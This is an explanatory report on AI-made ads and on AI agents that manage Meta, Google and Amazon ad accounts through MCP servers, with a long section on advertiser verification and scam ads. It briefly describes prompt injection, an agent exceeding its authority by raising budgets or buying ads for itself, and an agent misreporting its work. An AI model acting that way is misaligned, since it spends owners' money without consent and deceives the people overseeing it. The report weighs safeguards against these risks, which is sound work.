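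A false price is harder for an outsider to spot. *Meta's AI ads included unapproved discounts* (Hutchinson, November 2026) reported that Meta's AI ad tools had shown customers discount offers even when promotions were turned off. A shop may then have to honour a price it never set or disappoint the customer.

This makes it harder to tell when an agent has exceeded its authority. Suppose the candle shop's owner finds an ad offering a discount that she doesn't give. The agent running her account may have written it, or Meta's software may have added it to an accurate ad. She could find out by comparing the text the agent submitted with the ad people saw, but only if somebody kept both.

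Neither report says how often such failures happen. Alex Schultz, Meta's chief marketing officer, says more than eight million advertisers use the company's generative tools. With so many users, two publicised failures could mean that the tools are very reliable or that few people check the ads. REI had ordered an ad for the bicycle, so this wasn't a case of an agent buying ads for itself. But it shows that a large company can go days without noticing what is running under its own name, even when the picture is absurd.

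### Approving 1,500 versions

A full Performance Max asset group can make 1,500 ads with one headline each. A person who spent ten seconds on each ad would need four hours and ten minutes to look at them all. If a format shows two headlines together, the 15 headlines form 105 pairs, so there are 10,500 possible ads, which would take about 29 hours to view. Replacing one headline in the single-headline format creates 100 new ads, which would take about 17 more minutes to view.

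The 1,500 ads contain only 40 parts (15 headlines, five descriptions and 20 images), which the owner can look over in under seven minutes. The usual reply is therefore that nobody needs to look at every combination, which is right if each part stays acceptable whatever appears beside it. But the software could put a headline promising sixty hours of burning time, which is true of her largest candle, above a photograph of her smallest. The ad would be false even though each part was accurate when she approved it. She could check all 300 pairs of headline and image in 50 minutes, which is dull but possible for a campaign that will run for months.

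A random sample is quicker, since she can check sixty ads in ten minutes. If one ad in twenty is faulty, she has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one faulty ad. If only one of the 1,500 is faulty, her chance is 4%. She will therefore probably catch a careless tool by sampling, but probably miss a single ad that somebody has hidden among the rest.

She could also approve rules instead of ads, for example that generated text must never mention a price. *Meta introduces new AI-powered tools at Ad Week 2026* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Meta was testing a way for brands to upload their strategy and their guidelines on tone. Rules cover ads that don't exist yet, including those that software assembles for each viewer, but they only work if the software follows them. Turning promotions off was one such rule, and the reported discounts appeared anyway. An owner who relies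 on rules still needs to look at some of the ads that people saw.

Approving the parts or the rules is probably the best use of a small business's time, since it catches bad wording with far less work than reading every ad. It helps much less against an unauthorised campaign, because whoever starts one can supply harmless-looking parts and, with enough access to the account, approve them too.

### Labels for generated ads

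Schultz also claimed in June 2026 that, in tests of ads meant to prompt an immediate response, even experienced ad makers could not tell AI-made ads from human-made ones. If he is right, viewers need a label to know the difference. Aaron Edwards of The Charles Group told Marketing Brew that most of his agency's clients worry about the legal risks of using generated images without disclosing them.

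Who has to label an ad varies. In November 2023 Meta announced that advertisers would have to declare certain realistic images, video and audio that they had digitally created or altered for political and social-issue ads. Google announced a similar rule for election ads that year. Neither rule covers a candle ad. Meta has also added its own "AI info" label to some ordinary ads made or heavily edited with its generative tools, and the advertiser doesn't have to do anything.

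A New York law signed in December 2025 requires whoever produces or creates an ad to disclose a synthetic performer, meaning a computer-made person who isn't recognisable as any particular real person. The duty applies only if they actually know that the performer is synthetic. Under the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, the supplier of a generative AI system must mark its output in a form that software can detect, and the business using the system must disclose deepfakes. These are generated or altered images, audio or video that could pass for real.

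Rules that depend on the advertiser's knowledge work poorly for tools that change ads on their own. REI could hardly have declared an alteration it didn't know about, whereas Meta was in a position to record it. Even a correct label shows a checker only how the ad was made, so ads from an authorised agent and from an agent without an accountable owner would get the same label.

### A goal and a bank account

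In Stratechery's 2025 *An Interview with Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg About AI*, Zuckerberg described his plan for Meta to run a business's ads from just a goal and a bank account. He said "you don't need any creative, you don't need any targeting demographic", and that the business wouldn't need to measure anything beyond reading the results Meta gave it. Businesses could still supply their own ads.

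Mark Zuckerberg repeated the idea at the payments company Stripe's conference. In Stripe's *A conversation with Mark Zuckerberg*, he describes a business saying what it is willing to pay and Meta delivering as many results as it can. He expected specialist creative companies to carry on, though small businesses might not need them. 404 Media quoted a later version of the idea from an earnings call, in which the software would also generate video and vary the ads for different people.

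Taken literally, the plan would remove the daily budget as well as the photograph and the headline. If the candle shop agrees to pay $25 for each sale and accepts as many sales as Meta can find, no one has a budget to compare with the spending. A jump from $50 a day to $500 would then look like strong sales. The owner would also rely on Meta's report to judge Meta's work, although she could still check it against her bank statement and the candles leaving the shop.

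The target date comes from a June 2025 Wall Street Journal report. According to Marketing Brew's summary, the report said full automation could arrive as soon as the end of 2026. Meta had released or announced most of the parts by October 2025.

| Part of the plan | Reported status in 2026 | What the advertiser still does |
|---|---|---|
| Headlines and main text | In use since November 2023 | Selects, edits or ignores the suggestions |
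| Altered pictures | In use, sometimes switched on by default | Finds the setting and checks the result |
| Video from still images | Launched in October | Supplies the images |
| One tool to analyse, generate and test ads | Open to selected advertisers from June | Describes the brand and directs the testing |
| Assistant that makes creative and changes targeting and budgets | Announced in October | Gives instructions in conversation |
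| Whole campaign from a product's web address and a budget | In testing in June, according to Clubic | Supplies the address and the budget |

The last row is closest to what Zuckerberg described, but it has the weakest support because Clubic gives no source for it. Social Media Today reported that the June tool for generating and testing ads was at first available only to selected advertisers, and PPC Land said Meta planned a wider release in the following months. The October assistant covers more of the work, but an advertiser who asks it for changes is still directing the campaign. This is thin evidence that an ordinary business can hand over a goal and a bank account and leave the rest to Meta, so the target is best treated as unmet as of December 2026.

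Small businesses may not get these tools first either. Digiday reported in June that Meta was focusing on bringing agent-based tools to larger companies. Those companies have staff who can check the output, and many don't want it. Hayley Owen of Deutsch told Marketing Brew that she had suggested Meta's creative tools to clients but had yet to find an interested brand, because brands had put so much effort into defining how they look and sound.

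Media buyers who spoke to Marketing Brew thought that full automation was probably much further off than the end of 2026. They have an interest in saying so, and Meta has an interest in promoting automation. With the June launch, Meta published an estimate, based on a study of more than a million campaigns, that advertisers earned $4.13 in revenue for each dollar they spent on its ads, 25% more than in 2022. The study used controlled experiments to estimate the effect of advertising, but the average doesn't separate generated ads from those that people made, so it doesn't settle who is right.

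Daniel Johnson of the agency We Scale Startups has made a more direct comparison, though only in his own work. He regularly tries Meta's creative tools and told Marketing Brew that they do consistently worse than the outside systems he uses. Those systems also generate his ads with AI, under detailed guidelines for each brand.

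## Letting an outside AI agent run the ad account

Daniel Johnson's outside systems make the ads, but somebody still has to load them into an account, set a budget and start the campaign. Since 29 April 2026, an outside AI agent has been able to do those jobs on Meta too. The candle shop's owner can type a request into Claude or ChatGPT, and the agent will build the campaign in her account.

The agent reaches the account through a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server that Meta runs. Anthropic, which makes Claude, launched the protocol in November 2024 and later donated it to the Linux Foundation. A service that follows MCP publishes a list of tools, describing each one and the inputs it needs. Any AI application that also follows MCP can read the list and call the tools, so nobody has to write a special program to connect Claude to Meta.

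### Connecting the candle shop

Jon Loomer's *Meta Ads AI Connectors and Claude* describes a setup that needs no code. The owner pastes the server's address into Claude's settings, clicks "Connect", logs in to Facebook and selects the business portfolios (groups of accounts and pages that a business manages) to connect. A free Claude plan is enough. On a team or enterprise plan, the organisation's owner has to add the connector first, so a larger company has one more chance to refuse the connection.

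The login uses OAuth, a standard that lets one application act for a person in another without her password. The application receives a token, a string of characters that grants it access. Developers can also generate a token themselves, and Meta's *Get started* lists seven permissions to request, including reading ads, managing ads and managing the business. A developer who requests all seven gets a token that can change campaigns, even if she only wanted reports.

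Loomer warns that the connector inherits all the account access of the person who logs in. For the candle shop, that may be a single account. A freelancer's portfolio may also contain her clients' accounts, and she can log in without involving them.

Once connected, the agent can see which tools it can use. Meta's *Ads MCP Server* sorts them into seven categories: reporting, creating and editing ads, product catalogues, checks on the data coming from the advertiser's website, help articles, experiments, and the account's activity log. Loomer counted 29 tools shortly after the launch. By mid-July, Meta's *Ad creation and management* listed 28 for creating and editing alone. Seventeen of those only look things up, and 11 change something, such as a budget or the list of customers an ad should reach. Because the list has grown, an owner who read it in May would need to read it again to know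 what the agent can do now.

Suppose she now asks for a campaign for beeswax candles at $50 a day. The agent would typically work through these steps:

1. Look up her ad account and the Facebook page that the ad will run under.
2. Create a campaign with an objective, and an ad set with a budget and an audience.
3. Create the creative from a photograph, a headline and a link, then create the ad that uses it.
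4. Show her a preview of the ad.
5. Ask whether to start the campaign and, if she agrees, call a separate tool that activates it.

Meta records changes to the account in its activity log, which people can also open in Ads Manager. Meta's *Activity logs* lists a tool that lets the agent search this log by object, time, type of event or user. Glama's *Get Meta Ad Account Activity Log*, an entry in a directory of MCP servers, describes another developer's tool for reading the log and shows that the log's fields include who acted, which application they used, what changed and when. A change by the owner's agent would therefore probably appear under her own name, and the application's name would be the best clue that she didn't make it by hand.

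The fields Glama lists don't include the request she typed. If she asked for $50 a day and the agent set $500, the log would show the $500, but she would have to find the $50 in her chat with Claude. She should also open the history page herself, because an agent that misunderstood a request may also describe its work incorrectly.

### Does a new campaign start paused?

Guides from the first weeks after the launch disagree about how much human approval the connection requires. *How to Set Up the Meta Ads MCP in 3 Steps*, a software vendor's guide (Nico, 2026), warned that it gives an AI full write access to a live account, with "No undo, no draft mode, no confirmation screen". Loomer wrote that new campaigns start paused and a person has to switch them on in Ads Manager, but also that Claude can activate things on request.

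According to Meta's documentation, the server's tools create campaigns, ad sets and ads in a paused state, and a separate tool activates them and "starts spending budget". A new campaign therefore doesn't run as soon as it is created, but the agent can start it without anyone opening Ads Manager.

The confirmation request in step 5 comes from the AI client, the application the owner is typing into. Meta doesn't describe a second request from its own server. An advertiser who uses home-made software may get a confirmation request only if the developer built one.

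Starting new campaigns paused also doesn't protect campaigns that are already running. The server has a tool for updating existing campaigns, and Meta doesn't mention a paused stage for those edits. Nico's warning seems about right for an agent that raises a running campaign's budget from $50 a day to $500.

Meta's command-line tool, released the same day, works in much the same way. A developer or an agent types short commands instead of writing a program. Holstein, Mayberry and colleagues (2026) explained in *Introducing Ads CLI* that the tool creates everything paused by default. Going live takes three more commands, one each for the campaign, the ad set and the ad. But Meta also designed the tool to run unattended, and a developer can turn off all its prompts. A script could then create and launch a campaign without anyone confirming it.

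In Meta's *Tutorials and Recipes*, the developer signs in to this tool with a token for a "system user", an identity that belongs to the business's software rather than to an employee. The agent's changes may then be easier to pick out in the log than if they were made under the owner's name, but someone still has to know who is responsible for the system user.

With the older Marketing API, the caller chooses whether a campaign starts paused. According to Meta's *Create an ad campaign*, each request must state the campaign's initial status, and developers can set it to paused until they finish the setup. So a checker who is told that "the agent's campaigns start paused" needs to ask which of the three routes the agent uses.

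### Who can connect, and when Meta reviews the app

Before April 2026, most outside software reached Meta's ad system through the Marketing API. The API required app review, API keys and a lot of engineering, according to PPC Land's *Meta opens its ad system to Claude and ChatGPT with new AI connectors* (2026). The new connectors removed most of that work for ordinary advertisers. Some advertisers were nervous about using them because others had reported losing their accounts that spring after connecting AI tools that Meta hadn't approved.

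On 16 July Meta opened the server to any developer with a Meta app, a registration that identifies a piece of software to Meta. Levitan and Patel (2026), in *Meta's ads MCP server is now available for developers*, said companies could now build the connection into a marketing platform, a data warehouse or an internal system. An employee might then change a campaign from inside a sales database without thinking of it as ad buying.

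Meta's own agents inside Ads Manager followed in October, at Advertising Week New York, as Engage reported.

If the connecting app manages data for other businesses, as an agency's would, its developer has to apply for a higher level of access and Meta reviews the app. A company that connects its own accounts through its own app doesn't need this review, and the candle shop's owner doesn't need an app if she uses Claude.

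This sensibly puts the review where one bad app could harm many advertisers. It doesn't help much with an unauthorised agent in a single account, because the agent looks like a tool the business has connected to its own ads. The review also happens before an app's users have given it any instructions.

Meta's ads server, where mistakes cost money directly, has given agents write access since its first day. Meta was more cautious with the server it launched in late June for engineers who build apps on its platform. PPC Land (2026) reported that this server had ten tools and let an agent change only one kind of setting.

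### Four decisions for the owner

The owner first has to decide whether the agent needs write access. Read-only access is enough to prepare a weekly report or look for broken links. It also prevents the agent from spending her money, though the agent can still mislead her.

Read-only access also limits the damage from prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Meta advises developers not to give write access to agents that process untrusted material. That is hard to follow in advertising because a useful agent reads customer reviews, competitors' ads and other people's websites. The owner could use one agent without write access to read outside material, and another to make changes using only what she passes on. If a single agent does both, a stranger's text could make it exceed its authority even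 if no one at the shop did anything wrong.

The same guidance describes separate "Read" and "Manage" settings for Meta's MCP servers, but the only server it lists is the one for engineers, so the ads login may not offer an owner the same settings.

Her next decision is which of Meta's rules to set for the ads server. A rule limits what an agent may do in a particular ad account or catalogue. For example, it can let the agent read results but not change budgets, campaigns or creative. Advertisers originally had to set these rules one account at a time in Meta's settings. Levitan and Patel's announcement, as updated on 22 September, also describes a way for software to set them across many accounts, so an agency could apply the same limits to every new client. This works only for accounts that already have access to rules in Ads Manager.

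Rules are more dependable than a confirmation from the AI client, because the advertiser sets them on Meta's side and they should apply whichever client she uses. She should make sure the agent can't change them. They are also the closest thing so far to a record of what she wanted. If she has forbidden budget changes and the agent tries to multiply the budget by ten, the attempt conflicts with a rule Meta already has on file. But if she allows the agent to write new ads, the rules may not show that she never meant to offer a discount.

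She then has to decide which permitted changes need her approval. Levitan and Patel suggest starting with an account that is read-only or requires approval, and widening the agent's permissions as confidence grows. But a trivial change and an expensive one may go through the same tool. Meta's update tool, for example, can rename a campaign or raise its budget. If her AI client offers to skip approval for that tool and she accepts after the fifth harmless renaming, the agent can also raise the budget without her approval.

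Her last decision is who may switch a campaign on. The agent could prepare everything, and a person could activate the campaign in Ads Manager. If the account's rules can stop the agent from activating campaigns, this is probably the best of the four for the effort involved. It takes one short visit per campaign, and an unwanted new campaign would stay paused and spend nothing until somebody found it. Changes to running campaigns would still need their own rule, with a spending limit as a backstop.

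### Google, Amazon and two smaller platforms

PPC Land wrote in April that Google's and Amazon's servers had both launched mainly for reading data. In October 2026 Google described its current release as read-only, with three tools: one lists the accounts a user can reach, one searches their data, and one explains what data is available. Google was also piloting a Google-hosted version with selected participants.

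Google's read-only limit applies only to this server. Google recommends pairing the server with a coding assistant that can write scripts to make changes. An agent that can run such scripts and has suitable credentials can change campaigns through Google's ordinary developer interface. A company that says its agent uses only a read-only server should therefore be able to say what else the agent can run.

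Despins (2026), in *Introducing the Amazon Ads MCP Server*, announced the server's open beta on 2 February. Agents can use it to create, update and delete campaigns, manage account settings and see billing data. It also has ready-made tools for whole tasks, including creating accounts. One tool builds a complete Sponsored Products campaign from a single request and leaves it for review and approval.

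Only Amazon Ads partners with active API credentials can join Amazon's closed beta for AI agents, so the candle shop's owner couldn't connect as easily as she can on Meta. According to PPC Land's *Amazon launches closed beta for AI agent advertising integration*, Amazon labels the tools that only read data so that an administrator can block the rest.

| Platform | Can an agent change campaigns through the official server? | Main limits |
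|---|---|---|
| Meta | Yes | New campaigns start paused; rules for each account |
| Google | No | Three tools, all for looking things up |
| Amazon | Yes, including deleting them | Partners only; administrators can block write tools |
| X | Yes | New campaigns always start paused; separate permissions for reading and writing |

Of the four, X most clearly separates permission to read from permission to write. An agent without write permission gets an error if it tries to change anything. Signing in from a second AI client through the same app also cancels the first client's access, which should make a forgotten connection less likely to stay active.

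Snap says an administrator approves each agent for the whole organisation, and each employee then authorises their own access. Where these are different people, one careless employee can't introduce a new agent alone. The candle shop's owner would do both steps herself, so nobody else would check her request.

### Approval by habit

The value of an approval step depends on whether the person reads the request. I know of no public data on advertising agents, so the best evidence comes from programming agents. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users of the company's programming agent approved 93% of its requests.

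A 93% approval rate alone doesn't show that owners are careless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful. A careful owner might reject those ten and another 60 that she doesn't like. A careless owner might reject 70 at random, catching on average fewer than one of the harmful requests. Both would have approved 93%. A useful study would plant harmful requests and count how many of them people approve.

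Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the programming agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong. This may well be a good way to supervise programming, where people can often undo a mistake. But an owner who stops an ad campaign after it has run all night has already spent that night's money.

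Older research on automation gives little reason to expect experience to fix the problem. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies of people monitoring automated systems. They found that people monitor less well when other tasks compete for their attention, that this happens to experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice doesn't prevent it. A shop owner who gets approval requests while serving customers faces the same competing demands.

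There is also commercial pressure to ask for approval less often. AdManage, which sells software for running ads, told Meta that an agent had found all 270 ads in an account in 2.4 seconds. Requiring a person to approve each step removes much of that speed.

If the AI client asks about every change, the beeswax campaign needs at least four approvals for steps that spend nothing (creating the campaign, ad set, creative and ad) before the owner is asked to approve spending. By then she may be clicking yes out of habit. It would be better to let the agent build paused campaigns freely and to require her approval only before it starts spending, raises a budget or publishes new wording.

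The request should also state the change in terms the owner can judge. In Meta's command-line tool, a developer enters a budget of $50 as 5000 because amounts are in cents. An owner who sees "daily budget: 50000" might not realise that she is approving $500. A request to "raise daily spending from $50 to $500" is much harder to approve by accident.

### How good the agents are at the work

Even an attentive owner may approve a bad change if the agent has misread the figures behind it. *AD-Bench* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ten models answer questions about advertising accounts. Researchers at Tencent had experts solve real requests from users of an ad platform. They recorded the experts' steps instead of their answers, so that they could repeat the steps later and get answers that matched the current data.

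The final test had 225 requests at three levels of difficulty. An easy request was for yesterday's total cost, a medium one was for the week-over-week growth in cost, and a hard one was to check whether the click-through rates of videos and images both passed a threshold.

Claude Opus 4.7 had the best overall score, answering 76.9% of requests correctly on the first attempt. It got 96.8% of the easy requests right, 82.9% of the medium ones and 61.4% of the hard ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better on the hard requests, at 63.9%, but the researchers also used it to grade the answers. Models released since then may do better.

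In 15 of the 52 requests that Claude Opus 4.7 got wrong, it broke an explicit instruction, such as which dates or campaigns to include. In eight, it used a wrong setting in a tool. Some requests had more than one kind of error. Hu and colleagues point out that each step can look plausible even when the final answer is wrong. A person approving the steps one by one could easily miss that a report covered seven days instead of thirty.

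One successful trial isn't much reassurance either, because an agent may get the same request wrong the next time. DeepSeek V4 answered 55.4% of the hard requests correctly on its first attempt, but got 73.5% right at least once in three attempts.

The models in AD-Bench only answered questions, so it doesn't test whether agents buy ads well or stay within their authority. But an agent with write access can act on a wrong answer. Suppose an owner asks her agent to pause any ad that has sold nothing in a week, which takes a calculation at about AD-Bench's middle difficulty level. If the agent failed as often as Claude Opus 4.7 did at that level, a weekly check would go wrong about once every six weeks, and the agent might pause her best ad.

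An agent can also harm a campaign by editing it too often. PPC Land explained that a large edit to an ad set can send it back to its learning phase, which typically lasts for 50 results. If the candle shop spends $50 a day and pays $25 for each sale, it needs 25 days to reach 50 sales. An agent that makes a large edit every week would keep the campaign in that phase indefinitely. A media buyer would already know this, but a Meta employee advised users to remind their agents about it.

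### Registering the buying agents

Some advertising companies want agents to identify themselves. IAB Tech Lab, which writes technical standards for online advertising, keeps an Agent Registry that had ten active entries in March 2026, according to PPC Land. The Ad Context Protocol, a proposed common language for agents that buy and sell ads, launched in October 2025 with six companies, including Scope3, Yahoo and PubMatic but not Meta or Google.

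A platform could use a registry to look up which company operates an agent. If the agent also added an unforgeable signature to its requests, the platform would know that they came from that company's software. This would help against impostors and give people with a complaint somebody to contact.

A registry entry wouldn't show that the candle shop had asked for the campaign, because an agent keeps the same entry whether or not it follows its instructions. An agent without an accountable owner might not register at all, but that would matter only if platforms turned unregistered agents away. It might also work through a registered product. The entry would then name the software's maker, which may know nothing about the campaign.

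A statement from the advertiser is missing. Websites already publish a file called ads.txt, another IAB Tech Lab standard, that names the companies allowed to sell their ad space. A similar list for buyers could let the candle shop name the agents that may buy ads for it and set a maximum budget for each. A platform could then refuse an unlisted agent, or a listed one that exceeded its limit by asking for $500 a day. The list would be only as reliable as the platform's check that the shop's owner wrote it.

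## Verifying the advertiser and tracing the payment

Advertiser verification means checking that the person or company behind an account is who it claims to be. Google has verified most of its advertisers, but Meta still lets many businesses advertise without proving who they are. A payment card is a second way to identify who is behind an account, because a bank has usually checked the cardholder's identity.

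### What an advertiser has to prove

The candle shop's owner can buy most kinds of ad on Meta with an ordinary user account. She opens it with an email address or phone number, plus a name and date of birth that she types in herself. Jeff Horwitz of Reuters called this ease of access a known weakness in an article of 31 December 2025 that draws on internal Meta documents. The article appears in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. If Meta bans an advertiser it never identified, the same person can sign up again.

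In March, Meta (2026) gave three possible reasons for asking some advertisers for more: where the ads run, a history of breaking its rules, and a type of ad that is prone to abuse. It didn't mention a spending level, though Reuters reported that Meta offers to verify some large advertisers. The rules also differ by country. There are separate versions for Thailand (Hyde-Carter, 2025, *Verification and Transparency Requirements for Select Advertisers Delivering Ads to Thailand*) and India (Meta, 2025, *Verification and Transparency Requirements for Advertisers Targeting Users in India*), and Meta has announced a third for Poland (2026, *Wzmacniamy w Polsce ochronę przed oszustwami*).

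| Situation | What Meta asks for |
|---|---|
| Opening an account | Email address or phone number, name, date of birth |
| Suspicious behaviour on the account | Proof of identity |
| Political ads in the United States, since 2018 | Valid identity document and a confirmed US address |
| Investment ads shown in India | Registration with the securities regulator or, for exempt advertisers, another check such as proof of identity |
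| Financial ads aimed at Poland | Proof of identity from every advertiser |
| Ads shown in Thailand, if the advertiser meets Meta's risk criteria | Verified details of who benefits from the ad and who pays for it |
| Any ad shown in Taiwan or Singapore | Verification of the advertiser |

The candle shop would probably meet only the first row unless something about the account looked wrong.

Google announced in 2020 that it would verify all its advertisers in stages, so an account could run ads before it was verified. Google asks individuals for identity documents and organisations for business records, and it shows the verified name and country to people who see the ads. In some countries, including the UK, financial firms also have to show that a regulator has authorised them.

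### How many advertisers are verified

Google said in 2025 that it had verified more than 90% of its advertisers. Meta usually reports the share of its ad revenue that comes from verified advertisers. According to Reuters, that share was 55% in 2024, and Meta put it at 70% in 2025. Meta wants to reach 90% by the end of 2026.

In Haberler's *Meta reklamverenlerin yüzde 90'ını doğrulamayı hedefliyor* (2026), published on 19 November, Meta's policy director for Turkey and Azerbaijan gave a newer figure, saying that 50% of "our advertisers" were verified. She may have meant advertisers worldwide or only those in her region. This figure counts advertisers rather than spending, so it needn't conflict with the 70%. Large advertisers are more likely to have been through the process, and both figures are right if the verified half spends $70 of every $100.

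Meta can also decide what counts as verified. Its staff noted in a November 2024 strategy document that by acting before the law required it, the company could "set our own definitions of verification". Google's 90% and Meta's target of 90% are therefore not necessarily comparable.

Meta says that the last 10% of its revenue will come from low-risk businesses, such as a local ice cream shop. Its total revenue in 2025 was more than $200 billion, according to WPXI's *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*, and nearly all of it comes from advertising. Even if Meta hits its target, unverified advertisers could still be buying about $20 billion of ads a year. The exemption is reasonable for fraud, since these businesses rarely run scams, but an AI agent buying harmless-looking ads for itself could easily pass for a small, low-risk business and so avoid verification.

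### What a payment method adds

Banks in most countries have to identify a customer before opening an account. When an advertiser pays by card, Meta benefits somewhat from that check without seeing the bank's file. It sees the card details and whether the bank approves the charge. Investigators with the right legal order can ask the bank for the customer's name.

An older account also has a billing history, which a new account with a new card lacks. If the candle shop has paid monthly with the same card for three years, someone has had 36 chances to see the charges and object.

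But an advertiser can pay without revealing who they are. In 2016, some Russian advertisers who posed as American political activists on Facebook paid in rubles, and their ads ran anyway. Reuters also reported that Beijing Tengze Technology was on an internal list of Meta's 200 biggest advertisers. Meta found that more than half of the company's ads broke its rules on deceptive practices, and at first responded by charging the company more. Reuters found that the company's registered address did not exist. Meta said it later cut ties with the company.

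Payment records are more useful after something has gone wrong. US prosecutors said in March 2025 that the FBI had seized $214 million from the promoters of a stock fraud that used Facebook and Instagram ads to find victims. The seven people charged were still at large. In a smaller case, a police investigator in Edmonton helped trace C$65,000 of victims' money to Nigeria but doubted that anyone could recover it. Investigators in both cases traced the victims' money, not the payments for ads, so these cases are only indirect evidence of what investigators could learn from ad payments.

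### What happened in Taiwan

In 2023, Taiwan passed a law requiring platforms to verify anyone advertising financial products. Its regulators weren't satisfied with Meta's response, and in 2024 they extended the requirement to all advertisers. They told Meta it would be fined $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its total profits in Taiwan, and the company complied.

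Before the change, about 18% of Meta's advertising in Taiwan, worth some $342 million a year, broke at least one of its rules on false advertising or banned products. Carrier Management's version of the Reuters article adds that unverified advertisers produced twice as much problematic advertising as those who had submitted their details. This doesn't prove that verification made anyone behave better. It may mostly separate honest advertisers from dishonest ones, who are presumably less willing to hand over their documents. That separation is still enough for a platform to keep out dishonest advertisers by refusing those who are unverified.

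In Meta's tests, verification immediately reduced scam ads by as much as 29% in the places that required it. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs reported much larger drops over a year, of 96% for investment scam ads and 94% for impersonation ads. But those figures cover only two kinds of scam, and Taiwan had also begun scanning Meta's ads with its own AI system and opened a portal where citizens could report them. The 29% is a better guide to the effect of verification alone, though "as much as" suggests that it was the best result.

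Some of the fraud kept out of Taiwan moved to other countries. Suppose a swindler spends $1,000 a day on one ad, split equally between Taiwan and three other markets. Once he can no longer advertise in Taiwan, Meta's software can spend the same $1,000 in the other three, at about $333 each instead of $250. This protects people in Taiwan but does little to hurt the swindler. Meta's staff saw this pattern in their own experiments and acknowledged in a March 2025 document that the harm moved along with the revenue. They concluded that verification would have to apply worldwide to avoid relocating the fraud.

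### Why Meta hasn't verified everyone

Meta's staff estimated that universal verification would cost about $2 billion to introduce. Blocking advertisers who remained unverified might also cost the company up to 4.8% of its revenue, or about $7.9 billion based on its 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion. Time was a smaller obstacle, since the work would take less than six weeks in any one country, according to the documents.

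Meta also consulted a company that verifies advertisers for Google. The price was at least $20 per advertiser, which one document called too expensive. Meta's spokesperson said Meta turned the company down because its process was too slow, regardless of price. For the candle shop, $20 is less than half of its daily ad budget, but a long wait could matter to someone who wants to advertise before Christmas.

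According to the documents, Meta settled on a "reactive only" policy of accepting universal verification only where lawmakers required it. Carrier Management's copy of the article describes a "playbook" for governments considering such a law. About a year ahead of the law, Meta would offer a voluntary scheme and ask for time to let it work. Six months later, it would require verification from "new and risky" advertisers. If a full mandate came anyway, it would ask for an extension. Staff planned to announce voluntary verification of all advertisers in 2025, but leadership cancelled this, and the documents don't explain why.

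Meta's spokesperson Andy Stone denied that the company had tried to stall or weaken regulation. He called verification "not a silver bullet" and said that it works best alongside other tools with more impact. He also said that user reports of scams had fallen by half in a year. In August 2026, Meta called the Reuters reporting unreliable and said the leaked documents had been quoted selectively.

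The 29% figure gives Stone some support, since at least 71% of the scam ads in those tests remained after verification. His denial about stalling is harder to reconcile with the documents. Meta's staff had written that identity checks were "commonly understood to be effective at reducing scam-risks", yet the company chose to wait for legislation. Its worldwide target of 90% goes beyond a purely reactive policy, but starting with the riskiest advertisers and leaving out the rest is also close to the middle stage of the playbook.

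### Where the law requires it

Taiwan and Singapore are the clearest examples of places with a legal duty to verify all advertisers. Taiwan fined Meta about $590,000 for four violations in 2025. Singapore told Reuters that it would broaden its measures, some of which require facial recognition to stop people impersonating public figures. Japan considered a mandate but didn't adopt one. Hong Kong relaxed draft rules that would have required platforms to verify financial advertisers, and Meta and Google signed a voluntary charter there.

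In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires platforms to tell viewers on whose behalf an ad appears and who paid for it, but declaring a name is easier than proving it. The act also makes the largest platforms assess and reduce the risks their services create, and the European Commission is using this duty to press for verification. On 3 December 2026, it announced a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect users from scam ads (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*). The Commission wants Meta to verify who is behind the ads it shows, according to Help Net Security's *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads* (2026). A senior EU official quoted in tv3.lt's *EK tyrimas* said that some of Meta's measures were easy to get round and didn't properly establish advertisers' identities.

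The finding is preliminary, and Meta rejects it. If the Commission confirms it, the fine could reach 6% of worldwide turnover, or more than $12 billion at the 2025 level. That is more than Meta estimated a year of universal verification would cost it in lost revenue and implementation.

EU lawmakers also reached a provisional deal on payment rules in November 2025. It would require companies that advertise financial services on the largest platforms to show that they are legally allowed to offer them. The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires the largest services to protect users from fraudulent ads, but the act itself doesn't require them to identify every advertiser.

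The United States has no general federal requirement that platforms verify advertisers. A bipartisan bill in Congress would make them do so or face penalties, as IBTimes UK's *Mark Cuban Says Facebook Knew* reported in autumn 2026. Campaigners are also promoting a model state law, the SAFE Platforms Act. They argue that scammers can move between platforms because the platforms share no standard process, according to *Check My Ads Launches Campaign Pressing Platforms to Curb Online Scams* (2026). An American candle shop can therefore face a strict check on Google and almost none on Meta.

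### Resellers and hijacked accounts

Verification works best when the person who proves their identity is also the person buying the ads, but in China, Meta often deals with intermediaries. The Chinese government blocks Facebook and Instagram but lets Chinese companies advertise on them to people abroad. Meta sells most of these ads through 11 large agencies, known as resellers, which place them through special agency accounts. The resellers recruit smaller agencies, which find the advertisers. As a result, Meta may know the reseller but not whose product is in the ad.

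Horwitz and Engen Tham reported on 15 December 2025 that Meta earned more than $18 billion from China in 2024. Meta's staff calculated that about 19% of this money came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. A special enforcement team cut the share to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary.

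Verifying the agencies didn't solve the problem. According to *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic* (Lazarus, 2025), Meta reinstated 4,000 of the smaller agencies in late 2024. They brought in ads worth $240 million a year, and roughly half of that money was tied to ads that broke Meta's safety rules. Meta soon stopped verifying new agencies again.

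Horwitz also tried the system himself. He gave his real name, told the agencies that he wanted to run banned ads, and paid in cryptocurrency. Each agency charged $30 or less to set up an account. His ads promised an absurd weekly return of 10% and reached more than 20,000 people in a week. Meta's system blocked him from aiming the ads at Taiwan or Singapore, which was the one clear success for verification.

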